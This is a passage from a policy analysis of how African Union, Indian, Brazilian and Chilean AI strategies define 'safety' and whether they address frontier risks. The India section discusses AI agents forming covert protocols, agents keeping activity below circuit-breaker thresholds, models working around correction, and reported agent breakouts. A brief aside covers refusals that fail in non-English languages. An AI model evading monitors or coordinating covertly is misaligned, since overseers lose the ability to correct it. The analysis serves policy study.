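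The most important omission is an item that the British called "weapon instruction". According to the annex, generative AI can assemble knowledge about physical attacks for violent groups, including attacks with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Developers were building safeguards of varying quality. Other barriers remained, such as the difficulty of getting components, equipment and practical know-how, but these had been falling and AI could make them fall faster. The AU's drafters had this document in front of them, and its few lines on weapon instruction cover the mass-casualty half of frontier safety.

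The AU probably left these weapons out because its drafters worked from the summary at the top of the annex. All three of the AU's bullet points come from that summary, which does not mention the weapons. They appear at the end of a more detailed list further down. The short versions of the European Guidelines similarly omit the sentences closest to frontier concerns. The AU's drafters may have cut the item deliberately, since they added three items of their own and so were not simply copying, but nothing in the text indicates that they did. The AU also introduces its list with "some of these threats include", so it does not claim that the list is complete.

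The main paper discusses loss of control, but the annex hardly touches on it. The annex mentions that AI systems can be unpredictable, and that experts disagree on whether generative AI is a step towards artificial general intelligence. Anyone who read only the annex, for a compact list of threats, would have missed the main paper's discussion.

The British assessors stopped at 2025 because they found progress too hard to predict beyond that, and they warned of "significant potential for technological surprise". They expected AI over the following 18 months to amplify existing risks more than create new ones. The AU based its plan for 2025 to 2030 on this assessment, whose forecast period was about to end. The AU's footnote omits the word "to" from the annex's title, so 2025 reads as the paper's date instead of the limit of its forecast.

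The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), dated May, two months before the final text, already contains the same definition and the same British list. It also recommends regulating AI-based surveillance, particularly where it hampers groups that defend other people's rights. By July, the AU had removed that recommendation and added one on child online safety. The final text still names illegal surveillance as a threat but does not recommend regulating it in this section. As with Europe's red lines, the surveillance cut weakened the protection of rights. The AU also dropped a plan for a shared knowledge base on AI safety and security. It is not clear who asked for these changes.

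### Wording that could carry more

Several phrases elsewhere in the strategy are broad enough to include frontier risk. The clearest is in the section on global governance, where the African Union (AU) wants its executive arm, the AU Commission, to lead Africa's part in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The strategy therefore does name frontier risk, and absorption is less complete than the definition of "safe and secure" suggests. But the AU treats existential risk as a subject for diplomats. "Safety and security" is one of the strategy's fifteen action areas, and the people who will write technical standards for it have no reason to start from the section on global governance.

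The AU also calls for African-led research on short-, medium- and long-term risks, and suggests funding it through fellowships and research chairs. A researcher could use such a grant to study loss of control. But the call lists people, societies, economies, the labour market, value systems and "their futures" as the things at risk, so a funding committee that followed it would more naturally choose a study of jobs. In one of its references to short-, medium- and long-term risks, the AU specifies "ethical" risks.

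The strategy calls on member states to develop "innovative and agile" rules for the safety and security challenges of "advanced and complex AI Systems". This is one of a list of calls to action that was not in the executive summary of the May draft. The AU does not define "advanced", so one regulator could apply it to frontier models and another, with equal justification, to a hospital's scanning software.

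The AU's less noticed proposal for an independent regional ethics board goes further than either. The board would review applications from research groups that plan to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with the potential to affect African societies significantly. It would review systems before they were built, based on their size and novelty rather than their purpose, which is roughly how frontier regulation works. The practical weakness is that developers would have to apply, and the companies that train the largest models are mostly in the United States and China. The AU itself lists the lack of computers powerful enough to train large models among Africa's main barriers. If the board had jurisdiction only over African research groups, it might not review a frontier system for a long time.

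In 2021, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted a resolution calling on states to maintain human control over AI, and proposed codifying this as a human rights principle. The strategy mentions the resolution only in its survey of earlier African initiatives. The drafters could easily have cited it in section 2.4.4.2, which does not otherwise address control of AI systems.

The AU undertakes to set up an expert group on AI, peace and security, hold an annual conference on AI safety and security, and designate a centre of excellence in the same field. The centre is to cover risks in the digital space, risks to political systems and democratic institutions, and risks to critical infrastructure. These are the same three headings as in the British summary. Weapon instruction was missing from the summary and then from the AU's list, so it is also missing from the centre's brief.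 A director could add it, but would have to justify going beyond the centre's terms of reference.

### What existed by 2026

The expert group exists less because of the strategy than because the AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with armed conflict, asked for a study of AI in June 2024, a month before the Executive Council met in Accra. TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI* reports that it has nine members. According to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*, they serve for four years and report every six months. Half of their mandate is to support the use of AI in peacebuilding, elections and other democratic processes, cybersecurity and early warning of conflict. The rest is to assess how AI affects peace, security and governance, and to advise on misinformation and on ethics in military operations.

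The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), adopted at a ministerial meeting on 16 April, is the clearest record of the state of African Union AI policy in 2026. The ministers were concerned about cybercrime, disinformation, privacy violations, technology-facilitated violence and "the potential weaponization of AI". They asked the Commission to speed up work on a comprehensive study and a Common African Position on AI, both still unfinished. The word "safety" does not appear in the communiqué.

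The ministers use "control" in two senses. When they write that Africa should "shape and control its AI technology", they mean that Africans should own it and set its direction. They also want rules in line with humanitarian law and "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it means that a person, not a machine, decides whether to attack. Neither sense covers the frontier AI concern that people could lose control of advanced systems. If a delegate raised "loss of control" in such a meeting, colleagues might well think it meant dependence on foreign cloud providers.

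Still, the ministers asked the Commission and the advisory group to keep monitoring AI and to report periodically on "emerging risks", with recommendations for regulation. The request is open-ended and the Council deals with organised violence, so a briefing on AI and biological weapons would be appropriate. The request is a better opportunity to raise such risks than the centre's terms of reference, if someone on the advisory group has the expertise to use it.

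Outside observers have found other gaps in the Council's agenda. In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Solomon Ayele Dersso and Previne Habu (2026) of Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the AU, count three Council sessions on AI, in June 2024, March 2025 and April 2026, and see a turn from enthusiasm to realism in the last. They want more attention to autonomous weapons and drone warfare, data centres' use of electricity and water, jobs lost to automation, and human rights, including biometric surveillance. They also warn that different parts of the AU are starting separate AI initiatives that may not fit together. These concerns are sensible for a continent where drones are already common in several wars. But their recommendations don't cover AI help with biological weapons or the loss of control of advanced models, so even a critical reading of the Council's work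 omits frontier safety.

In April 2026, the Council directed the Commission only to "explore" a centre of excellence for AI in general, although the AU had planned to designate a centre by the end of that year. The proposed centre would do research, coordinate policy, build technical expertise and help with "the responsible integration of AI" into the AU's peace and security work. It is a different institution from the one in the strategy.

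Meanwhile, the University of Cape Town had opened the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which is close to the original idea. The university runs the hub with the Global Center on AI Governance. Julius (2025), in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, dates the launch to 28 September 2025. The British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) fund the hub, according to the university's *Join us for the launch of the African Hub on AI Safety*. The AU does not appear to have designated the hub as its own centre, since the idea was still something to "explore" in 2026.

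The hub's agenda is wider than the AU's definition of safety. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* presents the funder's view, which connects AI safety with democratic resilience and a stronger African voice in global safety debates. ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025) also mentions research on the impacts of "advanced AI" and tests of ways to reduce its risks. Of the bodies that had taken up AI safety by 2026, the hub is the most likely to work on frontier models. However, it depends on foreign donors and has no powers over any developer or government.

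There is no obvious public record of the annual conference, though it may still have taken place. The AU did hold a large meeting in Addis Ababa in May 2025. The African Union's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration* records participants from more than 40 African countries, and the meeting's theme was the same as the document's title.

Some African experts reject the existing meanings of "safe" altogether. At a February 2026 roundtable on "safe and trusted AI", the panel tried to define the phrase for Africa. According to the session summary, Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), one ambassador said the outcomes to avoid are systems that create dependency instead of building capacity, and systems that take African data while the value accumulates elsewhere. By that definition, an accurate, secure and fair system under full human control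 could still be unsafe because of who owns it.

### A response from African researchers

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025), published in August by 25 researchers and practitioners, is the fullest attempt so far to say what AI safety should mean for the continent. Its second author, Rachel Adams, is among the people the AU thanks for contributing to its strategy, and her organisation went on to co-lead the Cape Town hub. Few people work on AI safety in Africa, so agreement among their publications should not count as independent confirmation.

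Their starting point is different from the AU's. They describe AI safety as a scientific field that deals with the risks of frontier models, including security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks. Most accounts that include bias and jobs under "safety" start from products, while this one starts from the most capable models and covers every kind of harm they might do. For their own paper, the researchers define safety somewhat differently, as concerning "significant threats" to the security of humanity and the environment. Either definition could cover both unemployment and a pandemic that someone started with a model's help.

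They then divide the debate into "immediate" risks, which are operational and short-term, and "remote" risks, which are long-term and potentially catastrophic. This combines two separate questions, how bad an event would be and how soon it could happen, so that anything catastrophic is far away by definition. That was debatable even in August 2025, because developers were already adding safeguards against biological misuse, and it has become harder to defend since then. A health ministry that sees a risk labelled "remote" will reasonably spend its money on something else.

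The detailed analysis uses the three categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, the previous edition of the survey by Bengio and colleagues. Malicious use means deliberately using AI for a harmful purpose. Malfunction means physical, psychological, financial or legal harm from technical shortcomings. Systemic risks come from the wider effects of AI on society. These categories do not depend on time or severity, so they can include catastrophic cases without classifying them as remote.

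Segun and colleagues begin their discussion of malicious use with surveillance and elections. Police in Uganda credited facial recognition cameras with helping to track down more than 836 suspects, and activists there fear how a government with a poor human rights record will use the cameras. In Ghana, OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments about the presidential election. In Ethiopia, deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech aggravated ethnic conflict during the Tigray war. The researchers then discuss the influence of foreign companies such as Huawei, which plans to invest $430 million in African data centres.

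The evidence is uneven. The Ghanaian case is solid, because the company that ran the model found the accounts itself. But one example, the Nigerian government's request for access to delete Twitter posts, does not involve AI, and the cases of Ebola disinformation date from 2018 and 2020, before text generators were widely used. The Ebola cases show that false information can lead to attacks on health workers, but not how much worse AI makes the problem. Even so, the researchers can point to people these abuses have already harmed. Nobody can yet do that for a mass-casualty attack aided by a frontier model, and this difference is a large part of why African accounts of safety start with such abuses.

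Their main complaint about the global debate is that influential states increasingly concentrate on the technical side of AI safety, so governments may overlook the socioeconomic effects to which Africa is more exposed. This is the reverse of the worry that broader vocabulary absorbs the meaning of AI safety. They also find little activity in Africa, where only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete work on "safety, accuracy or reliability", a category so broad that it could include checking the accuracy of a crop forecast. In its summary of the paper, AI4D's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* names Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa as the states with meaningful activity. Some African countries have teams that respond to computer security incidents, but none had a dedicated AI safety institute.

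The first of the researchers' five proposals is to build policy around the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms, and another is to teach the public about AI. Both belong mainly to the product-and-rights meaning of AI safety, although a public that understands AI is also harder to deceive about frontier risk.

The proposal for an African AI Safety Institute matters more for frontier safety, since the institute would carry out research and testing. It could test whether a diagnostic tool works on African patients, or whether a new model could help someone make dangerous pathogens. Testing for pathogen risks requires specialist staff and, for closed models, access that only the developer can grant. An institute within a single ministry would have little leverage to negotiate that access, though one representing the whole continent might have more.

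The researchers also want an early warning system with sets of test questions, or benchmarks, in at least 25 African languages. These would serve inclusion, but they could also reveal dangerous faults that tests in English miss. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to culture a virus when asked in English but explain it when asked in Hausa. The developer's English-language tests would not detect this. African testers would be well placed to discover the gap, provided the benchmark included such questions.

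Their last proposal is an annual AI Safety and Security Forum at AU level. A year earlier, the AU had promised a nearly identical event, which it called a conference.

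## India's "safe and trusted AI"

*India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh et al., 2025), the country's main statement of AI policy, lists loss of control as one of six categories of AI risk and gives it a passage of its own. This frontier risk is missing from the African Union's list of main AI risks. The guidelines also tell regulators to give priority to harm that is already happening, and they leave most enforcement to existing data protection, consumer protection and criminal laws.

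### From "responsible" to "safe and trusted"

In 2021 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published papers on "responsible AI". The government's later phrase, "safe and trusted AI", names one of the seven pillars of the IndiaAI Mission, a public programme that mostly builds India's own AI capacity. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* puts the Mission's budget at 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion). Computing power accounts for 4,563 crore of this, and Indian foundation models (large general-purpose models) for 1,971 crore.

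In his foreword to the Guidelines, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, calls the pillar the foundation for all the others. He reasons that without trust and safety measures, the risks to society might hold back the adoption of AI. The same reasoning appears in the first of the document's seven principles: "Without trust, innovation and adoption will stagnate."

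The choice of "trusted" over "trustworthy" suits this purpose. People can trust a system that is not trustworthy, so a government could raise trust through advertising, without changing the software. The distinction was probably unintended, since the glossary describes India's AI Safety Institute as promoting "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation". The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution uses the same adjectives, but applies them to AI systems rather than innovation.

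The text took more than two years to produce. The government set up an advisory group in 2023, and its subcommittee wrote a draft that drew more than 2,500 public submissions. In July 2025 the ministry appointed a drafting committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. Two of its members were fellows of NITI Aayog, which gave the committee some continuity with the "responsible AI" papers. The government's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, unveiled the result on 5 November 2025 and summed up its spirit as "Do No Harm", according to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) linked to the official copy in its launch announcement.

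A committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published the seven principles, or "sutras", for the financial sector in August 2025, and Ravindran's committee adapted them for the rest of the economy. They are trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandability, and "safety, resilience and sustainability". The last groups safety with the environment, and under it Ravindran's committee asks for safeguards, robust systems and early warnings of anomalies. It recommends smaller models only because they use fewer resources, though they also tend to have fewer dangerous abilities.

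### What the pillar pays for

The pillar had 13 projects in October 2026, according to the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, quoted in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The committee describes the pillar's work by theme and does not name the projects. The table sorts these themes by the kind of problem they address. The last column is a judgement about what else the same tools could do.

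| Problem | Themes | What the tools are for | Possible use in frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Bias mitigation | Finding and reducing unfair differences in how a system treats people | Little |
| Privacy | Privacy-enhancing tools; machine unlearning | Training on personal data without exposing it; removing the effect of particular data from a trained model | Unlearning might also remove knowledge of how to make weapons |
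| Explainability | Explainable AI | Showing which factors led to a result | Might help reveal that a model has goals nobody intended |
| Deepfakes | Deepfake detection | Recognising synthetic images, video and voices | Little |
| Other | None named | | Tests for dangerous abilities, or for evasion of oversight, would belong here |

Everything the committee names falls under the product-and-rights meaning of safety, but its lists end with "etc.", so one of the 13 projects may well belong in the empty row. Some of the themes are also closer to frontier work than others. An engineer who can remove one patient's records from a model already has much of the skill needed to try the same with instructions for culturing a virus. The pillar could fund that work under its current name, but someone would have to think of requesting it.

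Deepfakes get attention because they already have victims who can go to the police. The committee calls them a "growing menace" that requires immediate action, and points out that women are harmed most.

### Six risks, one of them without an example

The introduction to the Guidelines addresses frontier AI more directly than the pillar does. The committee writes that some experts expect AI systems to outperform humans in communication, scientific research and creative work within the next decade, and asks what this would mean for governance if it were a real possibility. It also groups AI with nuclear energy, biotechnology and electricity as technologies that people can use for good or ill.

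The committee answers with six categories of risk. Malicious use includes deepfakes, poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead systems that run critical infrastructure. Two others are bias and discrimination, and failures of transparency, such as training a model on personal data without consent. "Systemic" risks are disruptions to the supply of AI, for instance because a few companies dominate the market. National security covers disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks and lethal autonomous weapons, so the list includes military uses, which the General Assembly left out of its definition.

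The remaining category is loss of control, which "could disrupt public order and safety". The committee gives an example for each of the other five categories but not for this one, so an official would have to look elsewhere to picture the problem. Public order is also an odd measure of the risk, because it suggests crowds and traffic.

The committee leaves out mass-casualty misuse. Its categories of malicious use and national security do not include help with biological or chemical weapons, although it had just compared AI with biotechnology. The committee plainly understands how such misuse works, because it describes a similar case. An AI model that analyses medical scans could also reveal the sex of a foetus, which would make it easier to break India's law against sex selection, so the committee wants the government to review that law. The scanning model can be accurate, secure and fair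 to every patient and still enable harm if a user puts its abilities to another purpose. A frontier model that can provide extensive information about pathogens presents the same problem on a much larger scale.

Officials also tend to drop loss of control when they shorten the list. The committee's ten-point overview includes only the other five categories. Sood's preface mentions deepfakes, misinformation, bias and threats to national security. In December 2025, the Press Information Bureau (2025) gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of what could go wrong. The summaries of the European Guidelines and the British annex had similar omissions.

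But the government included all six categories in a longer summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), published for the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. The gaps elsewhere therefore look more like careless editing than a decision to drop the subject.

### From loss of control to a circuit breaker

The phrase first appears in a part of the Guidelines about foresight. The committee notes that AI agents can now direct their own actions and work with other agents, and warns that advanced systems "may create covert protocols" or collaborate in ways that make security problems worse, spread disinformation and "cause disruptive loss of control". This was an unusually specific warning for a national policy in November 2025. It looked less speculative after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share their work.

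The committee prescribes monitoring standards, audit trails and a human "in the loop" at critical decision points to address covert coordination between AI agents. Monitoring suits the problem. Audit trails do too if investigators can understand what the agents wrote to each other, but a covert protocol is meant to prevent that. Human review is the weakest of the three, because two systems that have coordinated in secret may each present the reviewer with a reasonable proposal.

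The committee discusses the risk in full seven pages later, under the heading "Mitigating Loss of Control". It says the risk arises because AI systems "can evolve in ways that are difficult to fully predict". The main remedy is again human review at critical decision points, "where appropriate", so that people can check, override or add to an AI system's outputs before they do harm. The committee connects this with the "People First" principle, under which humans should, "as far as possible, have final control over AI systems".

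Where human review is too slow, as in high-speed algorithmic trading, the committee suggests circuit breakers, automated checks and limits built into the system. It also says critical sectors should have regular testing, monitoring, audit trails and reporting. The aim is to keep systems "within defined bounds", to notice risks early and to intervene by whatever means work, "whether human or otherwise".

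Suppose the ministry in the hypothetical pension example had let its chatbot approve payments. Under the Indian approach, a clerk would probably have to confirm each payment, or at least the large and unusual ones, and the software would cap daily payouts. These are sensible controls that would prevent many expensive mistakes, and they go well beyond the AU's definition of safety.

The clerk sees the proposed payment and perhaps a reason for it, but not how the model arrived at it. If the chatbot is right 999 times out of 1,000, she will soon approve its proposals without reading them. The committee does not discuss how much time or information a reviewer needs, or what happens when the reviewer is wrong. Its glossary defines "human in the loop" as involving human expertise in training and deployment "to actively improve system performance & reliability". A company could meet that definition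 by hiring people to correct a model's answers, without giving anyone the power to stop the model.

The circuit breaker is the only concrete mechanism in the passage that works without a person. On a stock exchange, it halts trading when prices move beyond a preset limit. It works because all orders go through the exchange, which can refuse them. Prices are also easy to measure, a halt does little lasting damage, and a trading program gains nothing by hiding its activity from the breaker.

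Few of these conditions hold for a capable AI agent on the open internet. Its actions don't pass through a single place where someone could halt them. It is unclear what measure would replace price, since a hundred requests to a foreign server may be an attack or an ordinary software update. An agent that had learned alarms interrupt its work might keep its activity just below the threshold. A breaker in one company's product would have no effect on copies of the model elsewhere. Circuit breakers are still worth having, but on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, they suit a "deviation" and become less useful as the event becomes more severe.

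Much of the frontier meaning survives in the passage. The committee accepts that nobody can fully predict these systems, that human supervision sometimes fails, and that people need a way to override the machine. It also treats control as a problem separate from accuracy and bias, which none of the four international texts does clearly. But in all its remedies, the committee assumes that the system will stop when told to. It attributes loss of control to software being unpredictable or fast, and doesn't consider that a model might pursue a goal its operators did not choose and work around the people who try to correct it.

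Attention to the model itself is also lost. Near the start of the Guidelines, the committee says India's general approach is to govern applications of AI through sector regulators "and not to regulate the underlying technology". The passage accordingly asks for controls on applications, but not for tests of what a model can do before anyone builds a product on it.

Five of the committee's six recommendations on risk mitigation begin with words such as "develop", "encourage" and "guide". The sixth begins with "require" and covers human oversight and other safeguards against loss of control, "especially in sensitive sectors involving critical infrastructure". This is an exception in a framework of mostly voluntary measures, though the committee doesn't say who should impose the requirement or under which law.

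When the Press Information Bureau summarised this in February 2026, it changed "require" to the equally strong "mandating" but dropped "especially", so the duty now seems to apply only in sensitive and critical sectors. The summary also replaced "final control" with "meaningful control", which the African ministers also used. This term is vaguer because, unlike "final control", it does not establish that the human's decision prevails if the human and the machine disagree.

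### Evidence of harm

Whether any of this leads to action depends on how regulators set their priorities. The committee wants an Indian risk assessment framework based on "empirical evidence of harm", and it advises regulators to prioritize cases of "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being". A regulator who wanted to act on frontier risk could cite the second criterion, because a model that helps someone prepare a biological attack is a threat to life. The first criterion alone would exclude most of frontier safety.

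Such a regulator would still need evidence, and the committee's plan for collecting it is designed for frequent, smaller harms. The committee proposes a national database of AI incidents, connected to local ones that regulators might run. Companies would report voluntarily and without fear of penalties. Officials would study what kinds of harm occur and why, and use the results to write the risk framework. This is a good method for a biased hiring tool, which will produce many complaints with a pattern among them, but the first report of a single catastrophe would come too late to help prevent it.

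The database could still give early warning if it included near misses, but that depends on which of the Guidelines' two definitions of an incident it uses. In the main text, the committee uses the OECD's definition, under which an incident leads to a specific harm. In the glossary, an incident is an event in which a system malfunctions, produces unintended outcomes or behaves unpredictably, "potentially causing harm". The British evaluation of July 2026, in which AI agents acted against real organisations and failed, would count under the glossary's definition but not under the OECD's, because nobody knows of any harm. The officials who build the database will have to choose one definition, and this may be the framework's most consequential choice for loss of control.

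The committee's attitude to first offences also comes from finance. It notes that the Reserve Bank's committee had recommended a "tolerant" stance towards "first time/one-off aberrations", while insisting that enforcement should concentrate on preventing harm. Tolerance makes sense for a lender whose chatbot misquotes an interest rate once and then corrects it, but it is a poor rule for disasters.

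The committee considered existing statutes able to deal with many of the risks, and a separate AI law unnecessary "given the current assessment of risks". An annex matches seven examples of AI harm with the statutes that apply: sexual images of children, impersonation by deepfake, the use of personal data without consent, misleading advertisements for AI services, breach of copyright, market manipulation and discrimination in hiring. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act covers the data, the Consumer Protection Act covers the advertisements, and laws on disability, transgender rights, wages and caste cover different parts of discrimination.

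This covers nearly all of the product-and-rights meaning of safety, with a statute for each part, but it leaves out loss of control. The closest provision in the committee's longer survey of Indian law is a 2022 rule that requires organisations to report cybersecurity incidents to CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, within six hours and to keep their logs for 180 days. The rule would help after an AI agent had broken into a system, but it would not require developers to find out beforehand whether their models could do so.

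The committee favours protecting privacy through software as well as statutes. In this "techno-legal" approach, engineers build a legal rule into the software so that the rule is difficult to break. The committee's main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, or DEPA, which began in Indian finance and uses digital tokens to record a person's consent to data sharing. A version for AI training would make a developer's use of personal data easier to audit. The committee acknowledges limits, including some loss of performance and a "limited role" in governing what a model does after training. The ministry launched a handbook for the AI training version on 31 October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026).

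The same approach could apply to loss of control, because a hard limit on what an agent can access is also a rule built into software. The committee mentions system-level constraints, which are similar, but its techno-legal examples cover content authentication, privacy and transparency in automated decisions.

The committee recommends foresight research, simulation exercises and scenario planning for future risks, and it expects new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities". Its action plan lists horizon scanning and new laws as long-term measures, and tools against bias and deepfakes as short-term ones.

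### An institute without a definition

The glossary of the Guidelines has 28 entries, including one for the AI Safety Institute but none for AI safety, frontier AI or loss of control. It defines "red teaming" as a simulated attack that tests the security of an organisation and its information systems, whereas frontier developers use the term for attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

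The committee shows what it means by AI safety through its list of the Institute's functions rather than a definition. The Institute should promote "AI safety tools in areas such bias mitigation, fairness testing, and explainability". It should also forecast the effects of AI and study issues in online safety, privacy, data governance, labour and competition. These examples give AI safety the product-and-rights meaning. The absorption is less obvious here than in the UNESCO or AU texts because the same committee had written sensibly about loss of control a few pages earlier.

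The other functions on the list are broadly worded. The Institute is to analyse emerging risks, draft standards and testing methods, train officials, advise the government's policy bodies and represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes. The committee also says the Institute should "test and evaluate AI systems for risks". A director could cite that wording to examine whether a new model helps novices with pathogens. But the Institute would have no power to make a foreign developer hand over a model or its test results, and enforcement would remain with the sector regulators.

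It is unclear whether the Institute exists. Krishnan's foreword treats it as already set up, and the committee calls it "recently established". Three months later, the Press Information Bureau listed it among the new institutions the committee had recommended establishing. In October 2026, Shrivastava was still looking ahead to its "formal constitution", in Business Standard's words.

*India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, a Hindustan Times opinion piece published on 1 October 2026, gives the clearest timeline of the Institute. Its author is Rudra Chaudhuri, a vice president at the Global Innovation Square, a policy initiative. The ministry announced the Institute in January 2025 as a hub that would connect companies and research institutions, and it advertised for a director in May 2026. By Chaudhuri's account, the Institute was not yet operating when he wrote. It had no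 director and does not appear to have published a model evaluation or any research of its own by then.

Chaudhuri begins with frontier AI, citing the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment and AI companies' proposals for common standards. But his first complaint is that nobody in India can independently check whether a model is fit for the Indian market. He wants to know whether models are safe "from an Indian point of view" and whether they work in Indian languages and contexts. He also wants tests for the armed forces, whose possible uses of AI range from payroll to targeting. He switches between the two meanings of safety without saying so, but this doesn't weaken his argument, because one well-staffed laboratory could test for both.

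Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, told the conference where Shrivastava spoke that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". Chaudhuri writes that work on Indian benchmarks is under way. Both can be right if none of that work is finished. Chaudhuri adds that a benchmark's usefulness depends on the institution that can apply it.

### A governance group with "Economic" in its name

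The committee had also proposed an AI Governance Group, a small permanent body chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, to coordinate policy across the government. Business Standard's *Govt forms high-level inter-ministerial body to steer AI governance plan* reported on 16 April 2026 that the government had set up the body as the AI Governance and Economic Group, with Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, as chair. Mint's *AI governance*, an opinion piece written a year after the launch, counts the group and its supporting committee of experts among the recommendations the government has carried out.

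The new word in the group's name reflects its instructions. The group inherited the task of studying "the emerging risks of AI", regulatory gaps and the need for new laws, in almost the wording the drafting committee had suggested. Much of the rest of its instructions concerns jobs. The group is to assess AI's effects on the labour market in advance, plan for the transition, and draw up a ten-year roadmap for deployment.

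It will also sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based on whether the data, the skills and the legal framework are ready and whether the labour market can adjust. These criteria measure readiness, so a dangerous system could meet all four. The "defer" category would be a natural place for uses that are too dangerous for now, and it could include a frontier measure if someone added a criterion for danger.

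To explain why the government created the group, the official statement cites the Guidelines and the Economic Survey, which had asked for a body to match AI deployment with the labour market. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* instead says the need followed growing concern among experts about models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can break through existing digital defences. An unnamed official told the newspaper that Mythos was "just the start" and that all companies in the field would have similar or better abilities within two to three years.

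Both accounts may be true, but the published tasks fit the official one better. In April, officials described plans for a legal framework for AI companies, funding for a few uses of AI that could show results within 12 to 18 months, and retraining for workers. The group's expert committee, which includes Ravindran, has the job of assessing emerging capabilities, but by November 2026 there was no clear public sign that the group itself had examined a frontier model or made a decision about one.

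### A law with a way of stopping things

By then the government was reconsidering legislation. In December 2025 Krishnan had said that it was not planning an AI law. In July 2026 he said that India might need one, as Kumar reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (2026). Vaishnaw then announced a consultation paper on 8 October. He said its most important subject would be "safety related to AI use", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), and he dwelt on the danger of deepfakes.

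Fifteen days later he used different language, telling a conference in Delhi that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" and that control over agents, models, outcomes and processes "has to be in human hands". He said there must also be "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control". Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* notes that he did not explain how the law would require such a mechanism or who would control it. Still, his remarks covered models, which the Guidelines had generally left alone, and stopping a system, whereas the Guidelines mostly dealt with reviewing its outputs.

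The consultation paper was still in preparation in early November. Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* quotes an official who worried that strict rules from the ministry would affect everyone and preferred to let the regulators of banks, markets and other critical sectors go first. The worry is reasonable, because a hospital and a stock exchange need different rules. It is less clear which sector's regulator would have the authority to shut down a general-purpose model. A bank regulator can order a bank to turn off its assistant, but the same model keeps working for an airline and a newspaper.

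The telecoms regulator had already proposed AI rules for its own sector. Its draft guidelines of 30 October would make phone companies responsible for all the AI in their networks, including AI bought from vendors, and require them to report serious failures. A similar sector rule for pensions would require the ministry to report its chatbot's failures, but would not require the foreign developer to warn the ministry.

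## Brazil and Chile: AI bills in languages with one word for safety and security

Brazil and Chile are each working on a general AI law, which India has so far gone without, but neither had passed one by November 2026. Portuguese and Spanish, the languages of their legislators, each use one word for both safety and security ("segurança" and "seguridad"). The frontier meaning of safety could get lost in these countries because of the language alone.

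### One word, several meanings

Portuguese "segurança" and Spanish "seguridad" also cover policing, as in "segurança pública". India's AI Safety Institute and Britain's AI Security Institute would have the same name in either language, apart from the country. An official who hears "segurança da IA" without context could take it to mean protection from hackers, products that do not injure people, or police cameras.

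Portuguese speakers can distinguish safety from security. "Segurança da informação", information security, means keeping intruders out. A translator of the UN General Assembly's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" would probably avoid writing "seguros" twice, and can use "protegidos" (protected) for "secure". Brazil's drafters didn't have to make this distinction, because their formula has only two adjectives. Pacheco (2023) introduced the original bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, while he was president of the Senate, and it aims to ensure "sistemas seguros e confiáveis".

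The second adjective is also ambiguous. "Confiável" can mean reliable, which is an engineering quality, or trustworthy, which in AI policy usually stands for a whole list of qualities. The phrase could therefore be translated as "secure and reliable" or "safe and trustworthy". An unofficial English translation in an online archive of AI laws, AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), uses "safe and reliable". So does a business chamber's summary, BrazilCham's *Regulatory framework for artificial intelligence passes in Brazil’s Senate* (2025). A reader who searched either text for "trustworthy" would miss this phrase.

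The AGORA translator had to choose between "safe" and "secure" throughout the 2023 bill. The Portuguese has "seguro" or "segurança" each time.

| Part of the 2023 bill | English in AGORA | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Aims (Article 1) | "safe and reliable systems" | Open |
| Principles (Article 3) | "information security" | Intruders and leaks |
| Information owed to users (Article 7) | "security" measures, next to non-discrimination and reliability | Open |
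| Banned uses (Article 14) | "health or safety" | Harm to people |
| Biometric identification (Article 15) | "public security" | Policing |
| High-risk uses (Article 17) | "safety devices" | Equipment that controls traffic, water and electricity |
| Duties of companies (Article 19) | "security of systems" | Open |

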